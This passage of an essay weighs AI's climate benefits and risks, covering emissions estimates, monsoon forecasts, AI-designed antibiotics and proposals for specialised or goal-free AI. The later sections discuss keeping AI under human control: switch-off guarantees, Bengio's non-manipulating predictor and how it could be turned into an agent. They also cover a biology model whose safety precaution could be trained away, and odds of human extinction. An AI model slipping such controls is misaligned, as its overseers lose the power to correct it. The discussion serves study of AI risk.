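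This growth brings benefits as well as emissions. People are better off when they can afford to heat their homes properly, and most other things they buy with a higher income also improve their lives. An estimate of AI's effect on the climate should include the emissions, but a judgment about whether AI is worth building has to include the benefits too.

### Why nobody has a net balance

The available estimates, most of them for 2035, can at least go side by side.

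| Effect of AI | Change in emissions (billion tonnes a year) | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres | +0.35 | Demand after 2030 could be much higher |
| Economic growth | +0.4 to +1.5 | Assumes each unit of energy emits as much CO2 as today |
| Finding and producing oil and gas | up to +1.8 | Top of a range from an economic model |
| Savings, IEA | 0 to −1.4 | Depends on people adopting the tools |
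| Savings, Stern and colleagues | −3.2 to −5.4 | Depends partly on how much AI improves food |

The most optimistic figures add up to AI cutting emissions by more than 4 billion tonnes a year, and the most pessimistic to AI raising them by more than 3 billion. Neither total is a forecast, because the rows overlap and don't all cover the same gases. The estimates don't show whether AI helps or harms the climate overall.

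A fair estimate of AI's net effect on emissions would compare the world with AI to the same world without it. This requires knowing which power stations and solar farms people built because of data centres, how much electricity each kind of AI work uses, and which savings would have happened anyway. Companies hold much of the electricity data and publish little of it. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how deeply people use AI, and it wants technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically.

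Even with full disclosure, the hardest part would be estimating how AI changes economic growth and what people do with the money. Sterman and Turliuk have built their framework into En-ROADS, a climate simulator that lets users test different assumptions. This is a sensible way to find out which assumptions matter most, but it doesn't show which are true. Researchers could measure the effect of the contrail trial because flights on some routes operated as usual, but the world economy has no comparable control group.

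## From forecasts and inventions to less harm

Even a perfect climate model could not predict how hot the 2080s will be, because that depends partly on how much CO2 people emit before then. Climate scientists divide the uncertainty in a projection into three parts: natural variability, such as El Niño; differences between models, which can produce different amounts of warming from the same emissions; and human choices about emissions.

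Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how large each part is. They took 15 climate models, each run with three possible paths of future emissions, and drew a smooth curve through each of the 45 simulations. The wiggles around the curves gave them natural variability. The spread between different models' curves for the same emissions gave model differences, and the spread between the average curves for the three paths gave human choices. They measured each spread as a variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which let them add the parts together:

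total variance = natural variability + model differences + human choices

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the exercise with two later generations of models. The table gives their results for local temperature, averaged over a decade and over the whole globe. In each cell, the first figure is for the newer generation and the figure in brackets is for the older. The figure for natural variability is what remains after subtracting the other two.

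| Decade | Natural variability | Model differences | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% (55%) | 40% (14%) | 2% (31%) |
| 2045–2054 | 9% (9%) | 65% (26%) | 26% (65%) |
| 2085–2094 | 1% (2%) | 45% (24%) | 54% (74%) |

If AI removed every difference between the newer models, 55 per cent of the variance for 2085–2094 would remain. The width of a range scales with the square root of the variance, so the range of possible temperatures would shrink by only about a quarter (1 − √0.55). With the older models, it would shrink by about an eighth.

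The two generations of models differ partly because the emissions paths split in 2006 in the older ones and in 2015 in the newer ones. But the newer models also differ more from one another in how much warming they project. Hawkins and Sutton had warned that new models could increase this part of the uncertainty, because scientists sometimes discover processes that they had left out.

The share of the uncertainty due to human choices also depends on which emissions paths the researchers include. Both generations include one with very high emissions, which leads to far more warming than the 2.8 °C that UNEP expects from current policies. Without that path, the share would be smaller. That would be good news, but it would come from what people have already done about emissions rather than from better models.

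Lehner and colleagues found that in most places human choices contribute little to the uncertainty about rainfall at any point this century. Better models could therefore help more with rain than with temperature. But they cannot remove natural variability, which still accounts for more than 70 per cent of the uncertainty about winter rain near Seattle in the last decades of the century.

### What a better estimate is worth

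A narrower range can save money even if it doesn't change anyone's emissions. A city that expects the sea to rise by between 30 centimetres and a metre has to plan its sea wall for a rise of close to a metre. If scientists could rule out the top half of that range, the city could build a cheaper wall. Hawkins and Sutton argued on these grounds that better predictions could be enormously valuable, but did not calculate a figure.

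In 2015 Chris Hope, an economist at Cambridge, estimated the value of knowing the transient climate response more precisely. This is how much the planet has warmed by the time a steady rise in CO2 has doubled its concentration, and it is closely related to warming per tonne of CO2 emitted. Hope used an economic model of climate change to find the path of emissions that minimises the combined cost of climate damage and of cutting emissions. He then roughly halved the uncertainty about the climate response and recalculated the path. The reduced uncertainty was worth about $10.3 trillion in 2005 dollars if it came in time for decisions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it came in time for 2030.

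Even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, it would pay for a lot of climate science. But the calculation assumes that governments choose the best path for whatever the scientists find. Many have missed their own targets, and a better estimate is worth nothing to a government that would ignore it. Getting the answer ten years later would also reduce its value by only about 6 per cent, so Hope's result gives little support for hurrying AI to improve climate prediction.

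### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

The clearest benefits come from forecasts that reach people who have to make a decision soon. Millions of Indian farmers rely on the summer monsoon to water their crops. If they sow after the first good rain, a two-week dry spell afterwards can kill the seedlings, but waiting too long shortens their growing season.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages to 38 million farmers in 13 states, giving the chance that the lasting rains would start locally in each of the next four weeks. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasts were built. The messages gave probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A 30 per cent chance of a false start might be too high for a family that lives off one field, but acceptable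 to one with a second income.

They also set themselves an unusually honest test. In one area where the rains had not begun by 26 June, the record of past years gave a 9 per cent chance that they would begin in the following week. But that figure counts all the years when the rains came earlier, and a farmer looking at a dry field knows that this is not one of those years. The rains started later than 26 June in only about 21 per cent of years, so the farmer should expect:

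chance of rain starting next week = 9% ÷ 21% ≈ 42%

A forecast is useful only if it beats the 42 per cent estimate, and the AI models alone could not reliably do that more than a week ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two of them, NeuralGCM and the ECMWF's AI model, with a statistical model based on 124 years of rain-gauge records. When tested on past years with a standard score for probabilities, the combination beat the farmer's own reasoning by about 15 per cent at one week and by smaller amounts up to four weeks ahead.

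The monsoon of 2025 was a good test of the forecasts. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. The combined forecast was about as accurate as in a normal year, while the historical average did badly. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had already started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message went out.

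It is less clear how much the farmers gained. In surveys in two states, 31 to 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts, according to Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), an Indian government publication. The publication mentions no comparison group, and some of those farmers might have changed their plans anyway when the rain stopped. In Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers*, the economist Michael Kremer, who helped to develop the forecasts, estimates that farmers probably gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. A high return is believable because text messages cost almost nothing to send, but Kremer's estimate is not independent.

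A randomised trial gives better evidence, although it tested a different forecast, one from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana. The researchers first asked farmers when they expected the rains. They then randomly chose some villages to receive the forecast at least a month before the monsoon, some to receive crop insurance, and some to receive neither.

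About a third of the farmers had been too optimistic, so the forecast was bad news for them. Compared with similar farmers who did not receive it, they planted 22 per cent less land and bought 30 per cent less fertiliser. Their harvests and farm profits fell, but more of them ran another business. They also halved their debts and ended the season with over $560 more in net savings. Another third had been too pessimistic. They planted 15 per cent more land and harvested 22 per cent more, but their average profit did not clearly change.

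The forecast thus greatly changed what people did and probably left the first group better off, although crop yields alone would have suggested that it harmed them. Insurance, by contrast, encouraged farmers to spend more, especially the over-optimistic ones, who would have done better to spend less.

India's weather service has since launched its own AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). But the 2026 season was hard. On 15 May the service forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, five days early, but it was delayed. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) blame small farmers' trouble on weak local advice and limited irrigation as well as erratic rain. Better forecasts can improve the advice, but a farmer with no water and no other work has few ways to use even a perfect forecast.

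### From prototype to wide use

An invention takes longer to reach people than a text message does. The IEA's averages are 30 years from invention to first sale and 20 more to a mass market, but the time varies a lot. In a 2018 review of energy technologies, Robert Gross and colleagues found that the whole process took anything from 20 to almost 70 years.

AI seems likely to shorten the first stage most. But even if it eliminated that stage, something invented in 2026 would not reach a mass market until about 2046, and only faster manufacturing and construction could bring that date forward.

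Some of the main waits are much longer than the time it takes to build a solar farm. The table's figure for grid connections comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, and the others come from the IEA.

| Step | Typical time | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an invention to its first sale | 30 years or more | Finding materials, designing prototypes, choosing which tests to run |
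| Opening a new mine | About 16 years from discovery | Finding the ore and planning the mine |
| Connecting a power plant to the American grid | About 5 years, for plants finished in 2023 | The engineering studies |
| Building a long-distance power line | 5 to 15 years | Choosing the route and preparing applications |

AI could speed up only part of the permitting process. Between 2010 and 2018, American federal agencies took four and a half years on average to complete a full environmental review of a large project, and the final documents averaged more than 600 pages. An AI agent can draft a document that long in an afternoon, but the agency also has to survey wildlife through the seasons and listen to the people who live nearby. Opponents can then sue, and they can also use AI to write their objections.

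A new kind of battery is expensive until someone makes it in huge numbers, but few customers will order that many while the price is high. AI could help engineers find faults on a production line and waste fewer cells while they learn, but someone would still have to risk a few billion dollars on the first large factory.

Finance matters especially for wind and solar power because nearly all the cost comes at the start. A developer who borrows for 25 years at 10 per cent interest pays about 55 per cent more each year than one who borrows the same amount at 5 per cent. Developers in poorer countries often face the higher rate, so electricity from the same panels can cost more in a poor, sunny country than in a rich, cloudy one. Lenders charge more because they fear a currency crisis or a utility that doesn't pay its bills, and better solar panels do little to reduce either risk.

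Once a product is good enough, though, people can adopt it quickly. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up about one in twenty new cars sold in China in 2020 and nearly half in 2024. The lithium-ion battery was already about 30 years old by then, and China had spent many years subsidising its car makers and building its supply chains. Still, the speed suggests that a determined country can beat the average of 20 years from first sale to mass market.

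### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Dario Amodei takes these obstacles seriously. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay where he describes his hopes for clean energy and carbon removal, he also asks how much extra intelligence is worth when other things are in short supply. He compares this to the question economists ask about labour or land. For example, a tenth driver adds little to a farm that has only one tractor.

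He names several things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI. Cells and machines take time to work, so an experiment may take a month however clever the experimenter is. Some questions need data that nobody has collected, and chaotic systems are hard to predict. Physical laws set fixed limits. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. His examples of good technologies that people have held back include nuclear power, which suggests that inventing a clean source of energy is not most of the work.

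Amodei expects these limits to weaken over time, because a clever AI can find ways around some of them. It might design one experiment that replaces ten others, or a better simulation that replaces an experiment. He therefore thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries than about inventing technologies, partly because of human constraints.

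Energy seems to lie between the two. Designing a battery is like the biology he is confident about, whereas replacing a country's power stations is more like economic development. General AI has improved greatly since he wrote the essay in 2024, but it has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, which isn't possible for a question like whether a battery will last 15 years.

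### Politics and the price of solar panels

Noah Gordon argues in Jacobin that AI enthusiasts overlook who has the power to block or delay change. He sees their promises as a return to an old habit in climate economics. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus once assumed in his model that a future "backstop technology" could replace all fossil fuels. His models also gave much less weight to future harm than to present costs, on the assumption that future generations would be richer. Together, these assumptions made it look sensible to spend little on the problem now.

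Gordon's best example is carbon removal. Many scenarios in IPCC reports assume that it will grow about a thousandfold within two or three decades, but he points out that nobody makes money by doing it. People buy cheap batteries because they get to use them, whereas someone who pays to remove a tonne of CO2 gets almost nothing that the rest of the world doesn't also get.

The arithmetic supports him. Machines that filter CO2 from the air cost several hundred dollars or more for each tonne they remove, and a common target is $100. Even if AI helped engineers reach that target, using them to remove the 320 billion tonnes that UNEP's best remaining path requires would cost $32 trillion, or more than $400 billion a year until 2100. Governments would have to raise most of that through taxes or force companies to pay it. The world could afford the annual cost, which is about 0.4 per cent of its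 current annual output, but countries at the Antalya conference could not even agree on a text.

The reply to Gordon is that technology changes what politicians can do. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. When solar power was expensive, a government that wanted it had to make voters pay. Now many people buy panels to save money, whatever they think about the climate. Pakistani households and firms imported enormous numbers of panels in 2024, mainly to escape high prices and power cuts. Texas, which Republicans have governed for decades, builds more solar capacity than almost any other state. In 2025 its Senate passed several bills to restrict wind and solar power, but its House of Representatives passed none of them.

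Making clean energy cheap has not been enough everywhere. In March 2025, 21 Republican members of the US Congress signed a letter defending tax credits for clean energy, which had brought factories and jobs to many of their districts. A few months later, most of them voted for a law that ended the credits for wind and solar early, evidently giving more weight to their party's wishes than to the investment.

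Politics also helped make solar power cheap. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid, and households paid for this through their bills. Chinese companies built large factories to serve that market and others like it. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) found that research was the biggest cause of the fall in solar module prices since 1980, but that larger factories mattered almost as much after 2001. AI might do a good deal of the research, but somebody still has to create the market while the product costs more than what it replaces.

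The political objection is strongest where a clean technology will always cost more than doing nothing, as with carbon removal. It is also strong where powerful owners of old equipment would lose money. It is weakest where the clean product becomes the cheapest and ordinary buyers can choose it without anyone's permission. Gordon wants to bring AI under public control, partly for these reasons. That would help direct AI towards carbon removal and other things that no company can sell at a profit, but it would not make an unwilling government want to cut emissions.

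### Does hope of a rescue weaken action now?

If talk of AI inventing a solution made people less willing to cut emissions today, it could do harm even if some of the inventions arrived. Heiman makes this complaint in *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis*, while also believing that AI can play a crucial part in the move to clean energy. The worry is old, and psychologists have tested it with other technologies.

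Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults different texts to read, some about ways of removing CO2 from the air. People who read about machines that capture CO2, or about carbon removal in general, tended to see climate change as less of a threat, and this was linked to less support for cutting emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect. But the reduction in support was indirect, and in some groups other effects of the same text partly cancelled it.

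Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in Germany. They told some of their roughly 650 participants about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, then let everyone spend real money on cutting CO2 emissions. Those who had heard about the particles paid for more cuts, apparently because the idea frightened them.

Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens (2014) ran what are probably the experiments closest to the hopes about AI. Some people read that science was progressing fast and would soon bring environmental problems under control, while others read a text that questioned this. The optimistic text made people less inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways. Meijers and Rutjens thought this was because it made the world seem orderly and under control.

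These results suggest that a frightening technology may spur people to act, while a comforting one may make them relax a little. Company leaders usually present AI's climate benefits as comforting. But none of these experiments mentioned AI, and all of them measured ordinary people's reactions shortly after they read a text. They don't show whether governments and companies delay action because they expect technology to solve the problem, which matters more.

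Some evidence suggests that they do, though it comes from history rather than experiments. In 2009 the IEA set out a plan for about 100 large projects to capture and store CO2 by 2020. Governments and energy companies talked about "clean coal" throughout that period, and some new coal plants opened with space set aside for capture equipment. By 2020 only about 26 such projects were running worldwide, many of them at gas processing plants. We can't know how many of the coal plants would have opened without the promise of carbon capture, but it made them easier to defend.

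### Antibiotics, a second slow-moving risk

Antibiotic resistance builds up in a similar way to climate change. Each course of antibiotics kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones, so every patient who takes the drug makes it slightly less useful to everyone else. A large international study in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and would cause 39 million between 2025 and 2050.

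Researchers have made progress in using AI to invent new drugs. In August 2025 James Collins's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Cell* that it had used AI to design antibiotics unlike any existing ones. The team trained neural networks to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would kill a given bacterium. For gonorrhoea, they used these networks to search about 45 million small chemical fragments for a promising one, then used other programs to generate about 7 million complete molecules around it. For MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant form of a common skin bacterium, they let the programs design molecules freely and generated about 29 million.

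Making the molecules was much harder than designing them. Of the 80 the team chose for gonorrhoea, chemical suppliers could make only two, and one of those, NG1, worked. For MRSA, the team chose about 90 and made 22, of which six worked well. In mice, the best of these six, DN1, cleared MRSA skin infections, and NG1 worked against gonorrhoea.

Jonathan Stokes of McMaster University in Canada and his colleagues published another candidate, enterololin, two months later. It attacks a group of gut bacteria that can worsen Crohn's disease but spares most others. An AI model predicted in minutes which part of the bacterium the drug attacks, and laboratory work confirmed the prediction. The researchers estimated that the prediction and laboratory work together took about six months instead of the usual two years.

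Enterololin and the MIT drugs had not entered human trials by the end of 2025. Halicin had not either, although Collins's laboratory found it with AI in 2020 and newspapers around the world reported it as a breakthrough. Drugs that work in mice are often toxic or ineffective in people, and trials usually take several years. AI may help to predict toxicity and choose patients, but doctors still have to wait for infections to clear up and watch for side effects afterwards.

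The bigger problem comes after approval. The American company Achaogen won approval in June 2018 for plazomicin, which treats serious urinary infections that other drugs can't. The drug's sales that year were less than $1 million, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Melinta Therapeutics, which had four approved antibiotics on the market, did the same that December.

Doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve, because wide use would breed resistance. Patients who need it take it for a week or two, whereas someone might take a blood pressure drug for 30 years. Most infections still respond to old antibiotics that cost a few dollars. A new one that treats 5,000 patients a year at $5,000 each brings in $25 million, which may not even cover the cost of making it, selling it and running the further studies that regulators require.

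Achaogen had already discovered its drug, tested it and won approval, so cheaper discovery would not have saved the company. AI could reduce how much the next company has to earn back, but investors will still avoid a product that doctors are supposed to use as little as possible.

A fairly simple remedy is to pay drug makers a fixed yearly fee for an antibiotic, however much or little doctors use it. The makers then have a reliable income and no reason to push sales. The National Health Service in England has done this since 2022 for two antibiotics, paying up to £10 million a year for each. But England alone is too small a market to support a new drug. In the United States, members of Congress first introduced a bill for a similar scheme, the PASTEUR Act, in 2020, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

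The obstacle is political here too, but much smaller than for climate change. The versions of the American bill would have cost between a few billion dollars and about $11 billion in total, and no large industry stands to lose from a new antibiotic. A hospital can also start using one without first scrapping equipment meant to last 40 years. If governments agreed to pay, faster discovery with AI could start saving lives within a few years of a successful trial.

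## Whether specialised AI would be enough

The programs that designed those antibiotics can do almost nothing else, and nobody expects them to escape human control. The same goes for the models that forecast hurricanes or help planes avoid contrails. If systems like these could provide most of AI's help with slow-moving risks, people could get that help without the dangers of general AI or superintelligence.

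### Tools, but no autonomous all-rounders

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would allow most other AI, which he calls Tool AI. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is extremely capable but only at Go. A small chatbot can talk about anything but isn't very capable and does little on its own. Systems with two of the three properties would need careful management.

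In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre asks for guarantees about any tool that acts on its own. Each would include a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe that number, ideally a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. In 2025 such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, but somebody still has to define "under human control" precisely enough to prove it.

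Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people can still enjoy a benefit that comes late, but can't undo a catastrophe. That reply is weaker for a slow-moving risk, because the CO2 people emit during the wait will keep warming the planet.

He also describes climate change and antibiotic resistance as coordination problems, in which each party would lose too much by moving first. AI tools might help by modelling each side's incentives and finding deals that suit everyone. But the delegates at Antalya seem to have understood one another's positions well enough and still could not agree.

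### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could become superhuman at nearly every task without anyone building a single superhuman agent. AI research is itself made up of tasks, such as designing or testing a network. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each improvement speeds up the next. The result would be a large collection of AI services, including one that creates new services, and no system would need to rewrite itself.

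His best example is translation. A program that translates chemistry textbooks perfectly may need a lot of knowledge about chemistry, but its task ends when the text is translated, and money or power would not help it do that. Engineering could work in a similar way. One service might propose battery designs, a second simulate them and a third look for faults, while engineers choose what to build.

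Drexler thought a general agent would add nothing of value to such a collection. He also thought leaders would have little reason to hand their biggest decisions to AI, since the stakes are high and a few hours' delay seldom matters.

Companies have instead trained large general models, adapted each to thousands of tasks and sold them as agents, because many customers would like to hand over a whole job. Drexler may still be right that nobody needs such agents, and he did list the risk that AI services would make dangerous ones easier to build.

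### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes building AI that has broad knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

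Today's chatbots learn by imitating what people write, and then from rewards for answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did. If someone wrote on a web page that the sun caused recent warming, the system would record only that someone made this claim. It would then estimate separately whether the claim is true and why the author made it.

Such a system could help with research without running experiments itself. Suppose a new battery fails after 200 charges, either because the electrolyte cracks or because it reacts with the metal. The system would suggest the test likely to resolve the most uncertainty, which would be one where the two theories predict different results. People would run the test and add the result to the data. Bengio and colleagues think specialised networks might be enough for most research "for now", since most scientific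 questions belong to one field.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They say training should never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world, so that it has no reason to learn to manipulate people. The system could still become dangerous by accident, but serious harm would usually require many answers that were wrong in the same direction.

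A simplified example shows why that is unlikely. If a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, and each had a one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of getting all 20 would be:

0.1²⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

The multiplication works only if the errors are independent, so the proposed training method is meant to avoid anything that would push them in the same direction. As a further check, the system would estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with saying nothing, and withhold it if the increase was too large.

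The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the safety check will miss it. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished method for meeting them yet.

It would also be fairly easy to turn Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, follow its answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that laws and security measures would have to prevent it. LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, names climate change among the fields it could help. But LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions that the organisation's researchers are working on agentic extensions, which the proof does not cover. LawZero has raised just over $35 million, far less than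 the largest AI companies spend.

### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom first proposed a broader strategy called differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. He also conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows. If he is right, a ban would only delay a dangerous invention, but people could still change which technologies arrive before it.

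The order in which technologies are developed can matter enormously. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

Climate policy already speeds up some technologies to reduce the harm from others. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission technology as its main example of how timing can reduce harm. Solar panels are a substitute for coal plants, and governments that subsidised them early made coal easier to give up later. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it makes an existing power plant less harmful. In AI, the same approach might mean paying for weather models and alignment research while slowing work on general agents.

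To do this, people have to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), a later version of the paper, concludes that both are sometimes possible. AI is a hard case. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network they had designed for translation. It now underlies nearly all chatbots and several of the best weather models. Someone deciding in 2017 whether to speed up or slow down its development would have had little idea which was right.

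Slowing general AI also has a drawback. McAleese (2022) recommends differential development in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* but points out, as Bostrom does, that other existential risks would last longer without a well-aligned superintelligence to reduce them.

### General agents as researchers

The argument that science could do without general agents has become harder to make since they began producing major results. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

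The result has little direct use for climate science, even though weather models use versions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. Real air can't reach infinite speeds, because it is made of molecules and the equations stop describing it at very small scales. Weather models never get close to those scales, and the proof doesn't improve their starting measurements or their treatment of clouds.

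The biology result is less clear. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (October 2026) that a team there had already made essentially the same finding and shared it with Anthropic's model. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

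Even so, these results weaken the case for specialised AI. General agents could take on the Navier–Stokes problem as it stood, without anyone building a system for it. A climate scientist with an unusual question might likewise use a general agent instead of waiting years for the right tool.

Laboratories are also starting to use agents. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, describes systems that form a hypothesis, design and run the experiment, and use the result to choose the next one. ARIA calls them "AI Scientists", which is easily confused with Bengio's "Scientist AI". Bengio's system would leave the experiments to people, while these systems carry them out with automated equipment. That makes them faster but removes some of the points at which a person would notice a mistake.

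### Shared roots and separate dangers

Specialised and general AI are also hard to separate commercially. They run on the same kinds of chip, and Google DeepMind develops both weather models and the general model Gemini. Engineers who can train one kind can usually train the other. Companies use large models to train smaller, cheaper ones, a process called distillation. A ban on large general models could therefore make some specialised tools worse.

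But specialised systems often need very little computing power. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A limit on training computation strict enough to stop the largest general models could therefore still allow many scientific tools. The harder problem would be paying for chips and staff if general AI no longer brought in revenue.

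Some specialised tools are dangerous in their own right. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) discusses Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at designing them. But they also released the model for anyone to download, and Nielsen thinks further training could almost certainly undo the precaution quickly.

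A biology model can't do much good without learning things that could also do harm. Gene therapy, for example, uses modified viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system. The same trade-off applies to antibiotic resistance, one of the slow-moving risks, because engineered viruses may help to treat resistant infections. Weather models pose much less of a problem because a better rain forecast is hard to use as a weapon.

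### Which climate uses need which AI?

The table sorts the main climate uses by the kind of AI they seem to require.

| Climate use | Kind of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting storms and monsoons, avoiding contrails | Specialised, already in use or on trial | Past weather and satellite images supply the right answers for training |
| Cooling buildings, controlling fusion plasma | Specialised, tested on real equipment | There are a limited number of settings, and sensors quickly show whether a change worked |
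| Running thousands of climate simulations | Specialised, still unreliable on warming | The model only has to reproduce a simulation that scientists already have |
| Writing model code, reviewing studies, finding floods in news reports | General AI helps | The work mixes language, programming and judgment |
| Developing batteries and carbon capture | Specialised for screening, general AI helps with the rest | Someone has to plan varied tests and work out why they failed |
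| Preparing permits and grid studies | General AI helps | Every project has different documents and rules |
| Fitting many decades of energy inventions into a few years | Perhaps superintelligence | It would have to outdo the best human teams in many fields at once |
| Getting governments to agree and pay | None is enough | The main obstacle is conflicting interests |

Only one of these uses, inventing better batteries and cheaper carbon removal, might need superintelligence. People could probably do this without it, but it would take them longer. General AI is harder to give up because it already helps with several of the jobs in the table.

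A rough calculation shows how much warming the extra time might cause. Suppose an invention would eliminate a tenth of the world's CO2 emissions, and doing without general AI delayed it by ten years. People would emit about 43 billion tonnes more CO2, which by the formula for warming per tonne would add 0.02 °C. If the invention would eliminate half of all emissions, the delay would add about 0.1 °C. A delay of thirty years would triple both figures. These figures leave out the medicines and other benefits that would also be delayed, which for many people may be a stronger reason to want general AI than the climate is.

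## AI and climate change compared as existential risks

Waiting ten more years for a better battery is worthwhile if it avoids a serious chance of human extinction, but pointless if that chance is close to zero. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires estimating how dangerous AI and climate change are by the same measure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, according to Fortune (2023). He called climate change a huge risk too, but thought its solution was obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas it wasn't clear what to do about AI.

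### Permanent ruin or deaths this century

An existential catastrophe is one that humanity never recovers from, so it need not involve extinction. A collapse that the survivors could never rebuild from would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but it would not count because the population recovered within a few hundred years.

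The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could have descendants for millions of years. People who agree with Parfit will rank dangers by the chance of permanent ruin, while those who care more about deaths and suffering this century may rank them differently.

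A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that changes in heat and cold would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1 °C, and about 9 million if it warmed by 2.4 °C. UNEP's projection for current policies, 2.8 °C, is nearer the lower end. (Bressler left out floods, famine and war, so the full toll could be much higher.) For AI, the comparable figure is:

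expected deaths = chance of catastrophe × number of people killed

Some well-informed people put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent, and others put it at 0.12 per cent. With about 8.3 billion people alive, these estimates imply 830 million and 10 million expected deaths respectively. AI is the greater danger at 10 per cent, both in expected deaths and in the chance of extinction, but at 0.12 per cent climate change may well kill more people this century, even if AI is still as likely to end humanity.

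### Climate change as an existential risk

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Ord had trouble finding a way for warming to kill everyone. A runaway greenhouse effect that boiled away the oceans would do it, but human emissions seem very unlikely to cause one. Even in a much hotter world, people could live and grow food in some regions. Much of his estimate reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something.

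In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen. The highest emissions paths had become less likely, and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme estimates of how strongly the climate responds to CO2.

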